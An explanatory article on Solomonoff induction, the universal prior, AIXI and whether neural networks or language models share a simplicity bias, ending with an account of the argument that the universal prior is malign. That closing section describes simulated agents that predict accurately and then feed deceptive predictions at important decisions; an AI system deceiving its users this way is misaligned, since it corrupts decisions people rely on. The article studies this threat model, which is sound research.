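# Solomonoff induction and the universal prior in arguments about AI alignment

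## How Solomonoff induction works

Solomonoff induction is an idealized method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It takes every computer program that reproduces the data seen so far, gives shorter programs exponentially more weight, and computes the weighted average of their predictions. Ray Solomonoff outlined the method in a 1960 report and developed it in two 1964 papers. No computer can carry it out exactly, but it serves as a theoretical standard for how a learner with unlimited computing power could predict from very weak assumptions.

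AI alignment is the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Its researchers are interested in Solomonoff induction because training data rarely single out one way of behaving. Many different internal rules can produce the same good performance in training but lead to different behaviour afterwards. Solomonoff induction specifies exactly which rule an ideal learner would favour, and alignment researchers have built several pessimistic arguments on this. One is that agents inside the learner's own hypotheses could steer its predictions. Others are that a preference for simplicity cannot recover what people want from what they do, or that it favours models that behave well only as a means to some other goal.

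### Why data never settle the matter

Suppose an unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0, because it seems to return whatever goes in. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count about 288 quintillion functions that agree with all three observations, split evenly among the nineteen possible answers for 0. One of them is x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, which gives 9. A statistician who starts out treating all the functions as equally likely therefore learns nothing about 0 from the data and still gives each answer a probability of 1/19.

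A learner that does better than this must prefer some functions to others before it sees the data. Whatever produces this preference is called inductive bias. A bias's past successes do not solve the problem of choosing one, because those successes are more data, and countless rules about which biases work fit them equally well. This is a modern form of David Hume's problem of induction.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe two older principles that conflict. Epicurus recommended keeping every theory consistent with the observations. Ockham's razor, as they state it, is to keep only the simplest of these. Solomonoff combined the two by keeping every hypothesis that fits the observations and giving simpler ones more weight.

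Solomonoff worked within Bayesian statistics, where a reasoner starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and uses Bayes's rule to update it on evidence. Bayes's rule does not supply the prior. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) offered four models of induction. One derives a sequence's prior probability from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. A universal Turing machine is an abstract computer that can run any program. Solomonoff acknowledges in the abstract that the paper contains few rigorous results.

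Others supplied much of the rigour. Andrei Kolmogorov independently reached the same notion of complexity in 1963–64 while working on randomness and information, and Gregory Chaitin published a proper definition in 1969. The notion is now called Kolmogorov complexity, although Solomonoff had the idea first, as a by-product of his work on prediction. Leonid Levin, Kolmogorov's student, gave the prior itself a rigorous mathematical basis around 1970. Gács and Vitányi (2011) recount this history in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*. The definitions below follow Levin's cleaner form.

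### The universal prior

Fix a universal computer, the reference machine; it amounts to a choice of programming language, and another choice would give somewhat different program lengths. The machine reads a tape of bits from left to right and writes output bits from left to right, never erasing what it has written. Now fill the input tape with the results of fair coin flips. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. Since any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n, this probability is a sum:

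M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits, and a program counts only if the machine has read all of p, and nothing beyond it, by the time it has printed x. Prediction is then ordinary conditional probability. After the data x, the probability that the next bit is b is

M(xb) / M(x),

that is, the share of the weight behind x that also lies behind x followed by b. Programs that contradict the data drop out, and the survivors keep their relative weights.

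The rule about where a program ends keeps the total weight of all programs finite. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so if each had weight 2^−n, the strings of each length would add up to 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. Solomonoff's 1960 report dealt with this by adding an improvised factor that shrank with length. The standard solution is to make programs self-delimiting, which means that no program may be the beginning of another. The machine can then tell where each program stops without an end marker. The programs 0, 10 and 11 satisfy this condition, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 add up to 1. Adding 01 would break it, because a machine that had read the 0 would already have a complete program. A theorem called Kraft's inequality guarantees that the weights of any self-delimiting set total at most 1. The programs in the sum for M(x) meet the condition automatically,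 because once p has produced x, the sum leaves out longer strings that start with p.

M is not quite a probability distribution. Some programs print x and then nothing more, perhaps because they are caught in an endless loop, so their weight counts toward M(x) but not toward M(x0) or M(x1). Hence M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x). Mathematicians call a weighting that allows this shortfall a semimeasure. Solomonoff always preferred to rescale the numbers so that they summed to 1. Levin's unscaled version prevailed because it has a technical advantage concerning what a computer can find out about M.

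Calculating M(x) exactly requires knowing, for every program, whether it will ever print x. A program that has run for a billion steps without printing anything may print x on the next step or never, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which. This is the halting problem. A computer can still approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−|p| each time a program p prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell at any stage how much is still missing. After rescaling, M(x) can no longer be approximated even from below.

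Predictions are harder still, because each is a ratio of two totals that rise as the computation continues, so the estimate can move up or down. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) briefly presents an argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that a cleverer definition would not avoid the problem. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence in which every bit is one the predictor rates no more likely than the other. The predictor never learns this sequence, even though it is computable. Any method that eventually learns all computable patterns must therefore be uncomputable.

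### All the programs or only the shortest

Solomonoff induction uses all the programs that fit the data, although people often describe it as a search for the shortest one. The length of the shortest program is a separate quantity, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x). A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a program of a few dozen bits can print it, whereas a typical string of a million coin flips has no program much shorter than itself. Because M adds up the contributions of all the programs, eight programs of 103 bits together carry as much weight as one program of 100 bits.

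Solomonoff's 1960 report initially used only the shortest description, giving a string the probability 2^−n if that description had n digits. Gács and Vitányi object that this makes every probability a power of two and ignores every explanation but one. Summing over all programs fixes both problems, and the resulting probability M(x) remains close to the shortest-program estimate when both are measured in bits. If the shortest program that prints x (and possibly more after it) has n bits, then −log₂ M(x) is at most n and, up to a constant, at least n − 2 log₂ n. For n = 1,000 the possible gap is about 20 bits, which is small beside 1,000 but corresponds to a factor of about a million in probability. Considering only the shortest program is therefore reasonable for long stretches of data but unreliable for any single prediction.

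### A worked example

Suppose exactly three programs fit the data so far, with lengths of 10, 12 and 20 bits. Their weights are 2^−10, 2^−12 and 2^−20, which stand in the ratio 1,024 to 256 to 1. Dividing each by the total of 1,281 gives their shares after the data:

| Program | Weight | Share | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 2^−10 | 79.9% | 1 |
| 12 bits | 2^−12 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 20 bits | 2^−20 | 0.08% | 0 |

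Only the 10-bit program continues with a 1, so the probability of a 1 is about 0.80. The 12-bit program is a quarter as probable as the 10-bit program because it is two bits longer, and the 20-bit program is about a thousandth as probable because it is ten bits longer. All three fit the data equally well, so these differences come entirely from the prior.

If the next bit is 0, the 10-bit program is eliminated and the 12-bit program's share jumps to 99.6%. The two remaining programs might then agree for a long while before their predictions differ. If the data then match the 20-bit program, its share goes from 0.4% to 100% in a single step. The right hypothesis can take longer to dominate because of its low prior probability, but it is not excluded.

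### The central guarantee

Log loss is the usual measure of how much such a delay harms prediction. A predictor that gave probability q to the bit that occurred has a loss of −log₂ q bits, which is 0 for a probability of 1, 1 for a probability of one half, and about 10 for a probability of one in a thousand. Because probabilities along a sequence multiply, the losses add, and a predictor ν that gave the whole sequence x the probability ν(x) has a total loss of −log₂ ν(x). Log regret is one predictor's total loss minus another's on the same data.

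Now let ξ be a mixture, a weighted average of many predictors, in which ν has the weight w. The other members can only add to the total, so

ξ(x) ≥ w · ν(x), and therefore

−log₂ ξ(x) − (−log₂ ν(x)) ≤ −log₂ w.

The second line guarantees that the mixture's log regret against ν is never more than −log₂ w. This bound doesn't depend on the length of x or on any assumption about where x came from, so it holds even if an adversary chose x.

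M is a mixture of this kind. It includes probabilistic hypotheses because the first part of a program can describe a random process, such as a biased coin, and the remaining bits on the tape can supply the randomness. Ebtekar and colleagues show that each hypothesis has a weight of 2^−n, where n is the length of its description on the reference machine.

For the 20-bit program in the example, w is 2^−20 and the regret is at most 20 bits, however long the data are. The program makes no errors, so the mixture's total loss is also at most 20 bits. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 20 times. In the example, the mixture loses exactly 20 bits. It lost 9.7 bits before the first disagreement, when other programs had not yet been ruled out, then 2.3 bits on the unexpected 0, and 8.0 bits when the 12-bit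 program failed.

The bound limits the total loss but not where in the sequence it occurs, so all 20 bits could come from one confident mistake, when the mixture had assigned the actual outcome a probability of one in a million. The bound also loosens as the competing program gets longer. If a specialized method's code contains a billion bits of background knowledge, the mixture could fall a billion bits behind it. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness when they describe the "constants" in such bounds as large.

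Solomonoff's 1978 theorem limits the total prediction error for data that come from a computable probability distribution. The error is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over the entire infinite sequence. *Abstracts of Selected Publications* states that the expected total is at most −½ ln w, where w is again the weight of the true distribution; for w = 2^−20, the limit is about 6.9. The total can be finite only if the errors approach zero. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence with the binary digits of π in the even-numbered places and coin flips in the odd-numbered places. M comes to predict the digits of π with near certainty and settles at one half for the coin flips.

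### Charging for running time

Program length takes no account of how long a program runs. A 10-bit program that needs a trillion years to print its first bit has the same weight in M as one that finishes at once. Levin's time-bounded complexity, written Kt, adds a charge for time:

Kt(x) is the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t over all programs p that print x, where t is the number of steps p takes.

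Doubling the running time adds the same penalty as one extra bit of length. If the 10-bit program in the example took 2^20 steps (about a million) and the 12-bit program took 16, their total penalties would be 30 and 16, and the 12-bit program would be preferred instead.

Jürgen Schmidhuber built a prior on a similar principle. In *The New AI* (2003), he assumes that a machine with limited resources generates the data, and postulates that the total prior probability of all strings that take longer than t steps to compute should be at most inversely proportional to t. The resulting speed prior is the output distribution of a coin-flipping procedure. The machine starts with a small time budget. Each time the budget runs out, a coin flip either doubles it or ends the run, and each new random program bit halves the budget. Longer programs are therefore penalized twice, because their bits are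 less likely to be drawn and because each bit reduces the budget. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that a program's weight is 2^−2|p| / t up to a constant factor. They also proposed a variant with the weight 2^−|p| / t, which is M with each term divided by running time.

Both versions are computable, unlike M, but neither is practical. The known methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant, and Filan and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method exists for either. The variant loses little predictive power if the source of the data is efficient to compute. On a deterministic sequence that some program generates in polynomial time, its number of errors grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length.

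### From prediction to action

Solomonoff induction only predicts. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an ideal agent that also acts. At each step k it performs an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, and this continues until a final step m. Its hypotheses are programs q that take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards. AIXI keeps every program consistent with its history and weights each by 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is the program's length. It then picks the action that leads to the highest expected total of future reward, on the assumption that it will go on choosing in the same way at every later step. In symbols, following *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), the chosen action is

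arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q),

where each max ranges over the actions open at that step, each Σ over the observations and rewards that might follow, and the last Σ over the programs q that would return exactly that series of observations and rewards in response to those actions. Without the actions, this last sum would be M again, a point that *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) makes explicit. The alternating maxima and sums are ordinary planning: average over what the world may do, choose the best reply, and repeat to the end. AIXI itself stands outside the environment that its programs describe.

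*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Hutter, uses the same ingredients to define intelligence. Its measure takes an agent's expected total reward in every computable environment μ, multiplies each by 2^−K(μ), and adds the results, so success in simple environments counts most. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction. Neither AIXI nor the measure is computable, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the big crux.

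The total reward is bounded in these definitions. Without a bound, payoffs can grow faster than the weights shrink, because a short program can describe an enormous payoff. Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that expected utility is then undefined for a wide class of unbounded utility functions. Pascal's mugging illustrates the same problem. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to harm a vast number of people. However improbable the listener finds the threat, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying look like the better bet.

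## Whether the universal prior justifies simplicity, and whether neural networks share it

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his method "can serve as a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems" (quoted in Sterkenburg), and Hutter has argued for the same view. The method has a similar reputation on LessWrong, the online forum Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, where much of the early writing on AI alignment appeared. One post, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, describes the method as clearly "on the right track" but calls it confusing that a formal version of Ockham's razor needs a free parameter, the choice of reference machine.

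If Solomonoff induction is the gold standard for inductive reasoning, short programs deserve preference regardless of human taste, and a learner with enough computing power would benefit from preferring them too. Whether it is the gold standard depends on how many of its guarantees still hold once someone has to choose a universal Turing machine and run a computation.

### The choice of reference machine

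The usual defence against the charge of arbitrariness is the invariance theorem. Let U and V be two universal machines. U can run any program, including an interpreter for V's language, so any program for V also works on U with the interpreter placed in front of it. If the interpreter is c bits long, then for every string x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where the subscript marks the machine on which program length is measured. Similarly, the universal prior based on U gives x at least 2^−c times the probability that the prior based on V gives it. A predictor based on U therefore never loses more than c bits compared with one based on V, however long the data are.

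The theorem puts no limit on the constant c. For two machines fixed in advance, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero as a sequence grows. But Sterkenburg points out that for one particular sequence, the gap between two machines can be any size, because someone who has already seen the sequence can design a machine that prints it in response to a single bit. Suppose the data are ten zeros. On an ordinary machine, a very short program prints zeros forever, so the universal prior favours another zero. A different machine might use its shortest instruction for "print ten zeros, then ones", and on that machine the universal prior favours a 1. Both machines are universal, and the theorem guarantees only that predictions based on the second will recover after a limited loss.

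A limited loss may be tolerable for a predictor. It is a much weaker comfort for an agent, as Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed for AIXI. They start with an ordinary universal mixture of environments, ξ, with rewards between 0 and 1, and pick any computable policy π, such as doing nothing. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but pays a reward of 0 for ever after the first departure from it. The new prior is

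ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. This is still a universal prior, since every environment keeps some weight.

As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so nothing the agent sees can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, it stays about 99% sure that deviating from π means zero reward forever. The average future reward it expects from deviating is then slightly less than 0.01, so it will follow π whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. If the task is to predict bits and π gets every third bit right, AIXI with this prior keeps getting a third of them right, which is worse than guessing at random. A predictor cannot have this problem, because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted, whereas an agent never sees the results of actions it does not take.

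The indifference prior is defined by a machine that reads m random bits before the program itself and uses them to scramble the agent's first m actions. Averaged over all programs, those actions make no difference to what happens, so an agent that cares only about the first m steps has no reason to prefer any policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops a time-bounded version of AIXI from acting at all. With a suitable choice of machine, doing nothing scores close to the maximum on the Legg–Hutter intelligence measure.

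It is hard to dismiss these machines as contrived because nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller looked for a stable weighting of machines based on how easily they simulate one another and found that none exists. Another proposal is to accept only machines that have short interpreters to and from some standard machine. Someone would still have to choose the standard machine, and Leike and Hutter's bounds suggest that the restriction would not exclude dogmatic priors. For ε = 0.01, running the standard machine on the dogmatic one takes at most 7 extra bits, and the interpreter in the other direction is short if π is simple.

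Forcing the agent to explore helps more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts on it for a while. But one exploration method with a proven guarantee on every machine sometimes requires the agent to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

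### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam published his argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal inductive logic. For any computable predictor, his procedure builds an infinite sequence that defeats it. At each step, the procedure computes the predictor's probabilities for the next bit, given the sequence so far, and adds a bit with a probability of at most one half, choosing 0 in case of a tie. The predictor therefore has a log loss of at least one bit at every step, while a rival program that contains this procedure has no loss.

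Laplace's rule makes a good example. It sets the probability of a 1 at (ones seen + 1) / (bits seen + 2):

| Sequence so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit added |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |

The diagonal sequence for Laplace's rule is 010101…, an obvious pattern that the rule never learns. Adding a hypothesis for alternating bits fixes this, but the result is another computable predictor with its own diagonal sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues note that systematically adding such hypotheses makes the computation drastically longer and still leaves the predictor open to unlimited regret.

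Solomonoff induction escapes the diagonal argument only because no computer can carry out the argument's first step, which is to compute the method's probability for the next symbol. Sterkenburg considers whether a weaker standard of computability would allow a method that is both universal and in some sense usable. The universal prior looks promising because it belongs to the class over which it is universal, the semimeasures that a computer can approximate from below. But its predictions can't be approximated from below, because the estimates of them can move down as well as up. If the class is widened to include every predictor whose estimates eventually converge, the diagonal argument applies again, so no predictor in the class is universal for it. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method, and that coming close to one should not count as having one.

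### Two replies that do not combine

Defenders of the gold standard reply that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate, because predictions based on different machines converge. They also say that uncomputability is no obstacle, because a computer can approximate the ideal, for example by limiting the length and running time of the programs it considers. Sterkenburg cites the philosopher Sven Neth, who argued in 2023 that defenders cannot give both answers at once.

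The convergence result holds because any two universal priors agree about which events have probability zero. They agree because each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that each prior assigns probability one to the two sets of predictions merging. Computable approximations lose this agreement because, by Putnam's argument, each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and a different approximation may give that sequence a positive probability.

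On the sequence 010101…, Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. A mixture that puts half its weight on Laplace's rule and half on alternating bits becomes nearly certain of each next bit, so the two predictors disagree more as data accumulate. Sterkenburg observes that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction for some choice of machine and limits, so neither can be dismissed as a poor approximation. One could require all acceptable approximations to agree on what has probability zero, but they would then all rule out some computable sequence in advance, and the universal prior was attractive because it avoided that kind of assumption.

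A defender of Solomonoff induction can still give up the claim that it can be approximated and keep it only as an ideal. That position is consistent, but it doesn't help us choose which computable learner to build. The ideal's convergence guarantee is also limited, because for any two Solomonoff predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

### Whether the guarantee depends on simplicity

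Sterkenburg's most damaging point for Ockham's razor is that the central guarantee, a bound on log regret, does not depend on program length. The bound needs only a positive weight for each hypothesis. The weights must add up to no more than 1, so all but finitely many hypotheses must get very small ones, but nothing in the theory determines which. One can even define exactly the same family of universal priors without referring to short descriptions. Conversely, every probability distribution corresponds to a code in which likely things have short names, so every learner prefers what is simple in some code.

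On this view, the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, which gives little guidance to someone designing a learning algorithm. Any algorithm they can run lacks the universal reliability that made Solomonoff induction attractive. Sterkenburg recommends studying algorithms' particular biases and the kinds of data they suit. That seems right, but it gives no general reason to expect any one bias to work on a new problem.

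Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity is always relative to something, and propose measuring it relative to the information a learner already has. They give the reference machine a second tape, q, which holds all of that information, and count only the additional bits needed. The text of *Hamlet* takes many bits to specify for a machine with an empty tape, but a computer with an internet connection needs only a short command, and a reader who knows the play needs only the title. If a learner has access to a better programming language, its interpreter is on the tape too, so starting from the wrong machine adds few bits.

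Their main theorem compares this predictor with a rival whose code is p. On any data x, the predictor's log regret is at most

KM^q(x) − KM^(p,q)(x), plus a constant that depends only on the reference machine,

where KM^q(x) is −log₂ of the probability that the universal prior gives x when the machine can consult q, and KM^(p,q)(x) is the same quantity when it can consult p as well. The difference is the number of bits that the rival's code reveals about the data to someone who already has q. This improves considerably on the older bound, which grew with the length of the rival's code. A rival that contains a billion random bits unrelated to the data now gains no advantage from them, whereas one that contains the answers to the test can win by a wide margin. The authors also prove that no short program can create information of this kind, so no one can invent a much better predictor without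 knowing something more about the data.

This is the best available defence of the gold standard, and it answers much of the complaint that the choice of machine is arbitrary. As Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem guarantees only that no realistic alternative would do substantially better, not that the predictions will be accurate. It also assumes unlimited computing time. Its predictor is as uncomputable as the original, so Sterkenburg's objection that real approximations lose the guarantee still stands. Ebtekar and colleagues leave time-limited versions to future work.

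### What randomly chosen networks compute

Neural networks might share the universal prior's preference for simplicity, whether or not the prior justifies that preference. This could mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that networks favour functions that are simple in some sense, that this sense resembles program length, or that the preference explains why networks generalize (perform well on data they were not trained on).

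The evidence that networks have some simplicity bias is good. In an experiment that Sterkenburg describes, Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025) studied networks that compute Boolean functions, which turn a string of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. They set the network's parameters at random, without any training, recorded which function resulted, and repeated this to estimate how often each function comes up. The frequency of a function f roughly followed

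2^−K̃(f),

where K̃(f) is an estimate of its complexity based on Lempel–Ziv compression, a method that shortens data by finding repeated pieces. On this relation, a function whose compressed description is ten bits shorter comes up about a thousand times as often. The pattern hardly depended on which distribution the random parameters came from, and other complexity measures gave similar results. Since no training took place, the bias must come from how the network turns parameters into functions.

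Ebtekar and colleagues cite related results. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that functions a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large share of a wide network's parameter space, so a random search for parameters that fit the data will tend to find such functions. Arthur Jacot showed in 2026 that, under certain assumptions, a particular measure of parameter size in one common type of network is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. Nobody has yet shown that practical training methods minimize that measure.

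It is much less clear whether this bias resembles a preference for short programs. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, object that ordinary compressors detect repetition and uneven frequencies, which are only the most visible forms of regularity. A short program can generate the digits of π, but a Lempel–Ziv compressor detects almost no regularity in them. A network that agrees with such a compressor may therefore have learned to favour repetition. A better test would use sequences that compress equally well but differ in the length of the shortest programs that generate them. Small circuits are closer to short programs, but Ebtekar and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the bias extends to all short programs.

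### Whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction

Training can bring a neural network closer to Solomonoff induction. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks to predict the output of random programs run with a time limit. Zenil and colleagues argue that the networks' preference for short programs came from this data, since the training objective only rewarded matching it. Ebtekar and colleagues, however, argue that training data of any kind leave behaviour on new inputs undetermined, so when such networks predict well on inputs they have not seen, this must be partly due to a bias they had before training.

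Nathan Young and Michael Witbrock proposed in 2025 that transformers, the networks behind most language models, are bounded approximations of Solomonoff induction. Wan and Mei argued the same year that training a language model approximates the universal prior. Their construction, as Zenil and colleagues explain it, turns a trained model into a set of programs. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, uses the model's predictions to compress a text. The compressed text, the model and a decoder together form a program that prints the original. The better the model predicts the text, the shorter this program is, so training increases the total weight of these programs.

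That total is a lower bound on the text's probability under the universal prior, which also counts every other program that prints the text. The construction shows how a language model could form part of a Solomonoff-style predictor. But a lower bound can rise without getting close to the true value, and a later version of Wan and Mei's paper explicitly assumes that this one is close.

In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) finds a different fault with this line of work, including the earlier paper with Witbrock. Young argues that the standard method predicts a single sequence and has no natural way to learn from a dataset of many. Joining the sequences end to end introduces an order that may mean nothing. The hierarchical version starts with a weighting over all universal machines and updates it on each sequence, so training in effect selects the reference machine. Young proves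 that the resulting predictors form the same class as before and that their average excess error goes to zero as the dataset grows. The starting weighting over machines is still a free choice.

Zenil and colleagues reject the claim about language models. Standard training rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its data, and nothing in that objective gives a program of n bits the weight 2^−n. They grant that a network could still learn to do something similar, so they also ran tests. They listed 177,591 simple programs that output the digits 0, 1 and 2, including programs that repeat one digit, repeat a short pattern or compute each digit from the one or two before it. They then compared the predictions of 26 language models with those of a basic code that only counts digits. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 can never trail it by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. They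 measured how far each model trailed the code after 24 digits of the sequence on which that model did worst. The best model trailed by 4.5 bits, the median by 36.5 and the worst by 128.

These figures count against the strong claim, but less than they might seem to. The limit of 3.32 bits follows from a weight chosen for the test. The universal prior would give the digit-counting code a far smaller weight, because a program for it takes many more than 3.32 bits, so a predictor using that prior could trail the code by correspondingly more. On longer sequences of 256 digits, the three models nearest the limit settled at a deficit of about 7 to 13 bits, as a genuine mixture would. Three others kept falling further behind, which is harder to reconcile with any such mixture, though 256 digits are too few to show what happens in the long run. The format of the test also mattered. In one family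 of models, larger models seemed to follow program length more closely, but most of that trend disappeared when the digits had spaces between them. The paper also promotes its own methods for estimating program length, which gives its authors a stake in the dispute.

### Whether simplicity explains generalization

Mingard and colleagues suggest that networks generalize well because their bias towards simple functions matches the structure of real data. This is plausible, but it requires the data to be simple in the same sense as the functions the network is biased towards, which cannot be derived from Solomonoff's theory. Sterkenburg therefore regards the discovery of the bias as the start of an explanation, and thinks the next task is to find out which kinds of data the bias suits and where it fails.

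A smaller experiment by Zenil and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. They took 48 target programs from a list of 11,250, showed several predictors the first 16 bits of each program's output, and asked for the next 64. A predictor that gave more weight to the shorter compatible programs on the list got 65% of the bits right, while one that weighted all the compatible programs equally got 75%. Knowing the list evidently helped more than preferring its shorter programs. However, Zenil and colleagues drew the targets in equal numbers from four families of programs, so the sampling did not favor short programs. The preference would have helped in a world that produced short programs more often.

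Mingard and colleagues measured what networks compute with random parameters, before any training, whereas deployed models result from long optimization on particular data. Ebtekar and colleagues cite some experiments in which random search generalizes well, which suggests that the initial bias partly explains why networks generalize. How much of that bias survives practical training is still unknown, and predictions that simplicity bias will produce deceptive models depend on the answer.

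## The argument that the universal prior is malign

In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior could give dangerous predictions even to someone who could calculate it exactly. Its hypotheses include programs that simulate whole universes. Some of those universes contain intelligent agents that may want to influence anyone who relies on the prior. If they can steer important predictions, the prior is malign. The argument concerns the ideal method, so it does not depend on whether neural networks are also biased toward short programs.

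### How the agents would gain influence

Christiano imagines an AI system that records a stream of bits from a camera, conditions the universal prior on them and uses the predictions to make economically important decisions. His argument has four premises:

1. Some very short programs simulate universes with simple laws. The universal prior does not penalize running time, so life has as long as it needs to evolve and spread. The inhabitants eventually include consequentialists, agents that act to bring about outcomes they want.
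2. The consequentialists work out their own physics and notice that a short program could generate it. They realize that someone elsewhere may be treating bits from their universe as a prediction, and they look for the simplest places from which a program might read those bits.
3. They work out what data people elsewhere are trying to predict, and make those places display accurate continuations. When an important decision comes up, they display a false one that serves their own aims.
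4. Together, the programs that simulate such agents have a weight comparable to that of the honest program, which simulates the camera's own universe and reads off what the camera records.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) illustrates the argument with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A short program for reading data from this universe might sample a cell that was on at the start. Inhabitants who wanted influence would therefore take control of the region around that cell, and could leave the rest of their universe alone.

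One might object that a program that predicts accurately and then deceives must be longer than one that always predicts accurately. Xu replies that the program specifies only a universe and contains no instruction to deceive, because the deception follows from what the universe's inhabitants come to want.

The central guarantee of Solomonoff induction does not rule this out either, because it limits the total loss but not when the loss occurs. If the honest program is 1,000 bits long, the guarantee allows about fifty mistakes in which the actual outcome was given a one-in-a-million probability, and all of them could affect important decisions.

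### Counting the bits

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. The honest program needs u bits for the laws and starting conditions of the camera's universe, and s bits to point to the camera's data. The pointer is long because it has to pick out Earth, then one device on it, then the way that device stores what it records. (UDASSA, a theory about which observer one should expect to be, weights observers by the same sum of bits for a world and bits for a location in it.)

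A rival program needs v bits for another universe and c bits for a rule that reads data from somewhere its inhabitants control. The cost c also covers the chance that they bother to do any of this. If one civilization in a thousand does, that adds only 10 bits. Finally, the inhabitants may imitate many different data streams, and if they give this one a share of 2^−t, the rival needs another t bits. The totals are

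honest program: u + s

rival program: v + c + t.

Suppose the inhabitants imitated every data stream in proportion to its weight in the universal prior. Then t would be about u + s, and the rival would be longer than the honest program by v + c bits. But they can ignore streams that affect nothing they care about. If the streams worth influencing make up a fraction f of the prior's total weight, concentrating on them reduces t by log₂(1/f). The rival then outweighs the honest program when

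v + c < log₂(1/f).

Xu offers guesses for both sides. The rules of the Game of Life take 6 bytes in the most favourable programming language, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take 8, and a rule for reading the output 2. That makes 16 bytes, or 128 bits, within a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. On the other side, Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a reference machine that makes the agents' own universe especially simple to describe, so targeting those universes gains 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is important, targeting those decisions gains another 10, for a total of roughly 30 to 40 bits.

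These guesses count against the premise when put into the inequality. With a gain of 40 bits and a penalty of 128, the rival ends up 88 bits behind and has a negligible share of the prediction. Christiano guessed a much smaller penalty. He thought it plausible that the agents' share of the prior exceeds one in a million or one in a billion, which corresponds to a penalty of 20 or 30 bits, and the rival could then dominate the prediction.

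The gain could also be larger than 40 bits, because Xu's two factors leave out how rare decision-makers are. A program could read data from the middle of a star as easily as from a camera. If only one location in a quadrillion feeds a decision-maker's sensor, skipping the others saves another 50 bits. Xu also suggests that it takes at least a megabyte of information to establish that someone is using a particular version of the prior for an important decision. Saving that megabyte, or eight million bits, would settle the question. However, a megabyte of raw data may be largely predictable from a short description, and only the rarity of such decisions counts towards f. Xu admits that the reasoning behind this estimate may be backwards.

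Agents in different universes might also want different things, so that their efforts cancel out. Xu answers that weight falls so steeply with program length that the simplest interested civilization may dominate any given decision. If a hundred civilizations were equally simple, each could act with a probability of 1%, at a penalty of under 7 bits, and let the others act without interference the rest of the time. This requires them to cooperate without ever communicating, which is a strong assumption.

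### Whether the agents could know what to write

The AI researcher Michael Cohen objected that the agents would have no idea how to send a message. The machines that define the prior write their output on a tape they never read back, so the output doesn't affect the simulated universe. For every machine that writes a 1 in given circumstances, there is an equally simple one that writes a 0. The agents might control a conspicuous region of space without learning whether it affects the output. If they thought their simulation would end as soon as its output stopped matching the data, they would also have a strong reason never to deceive anyone.

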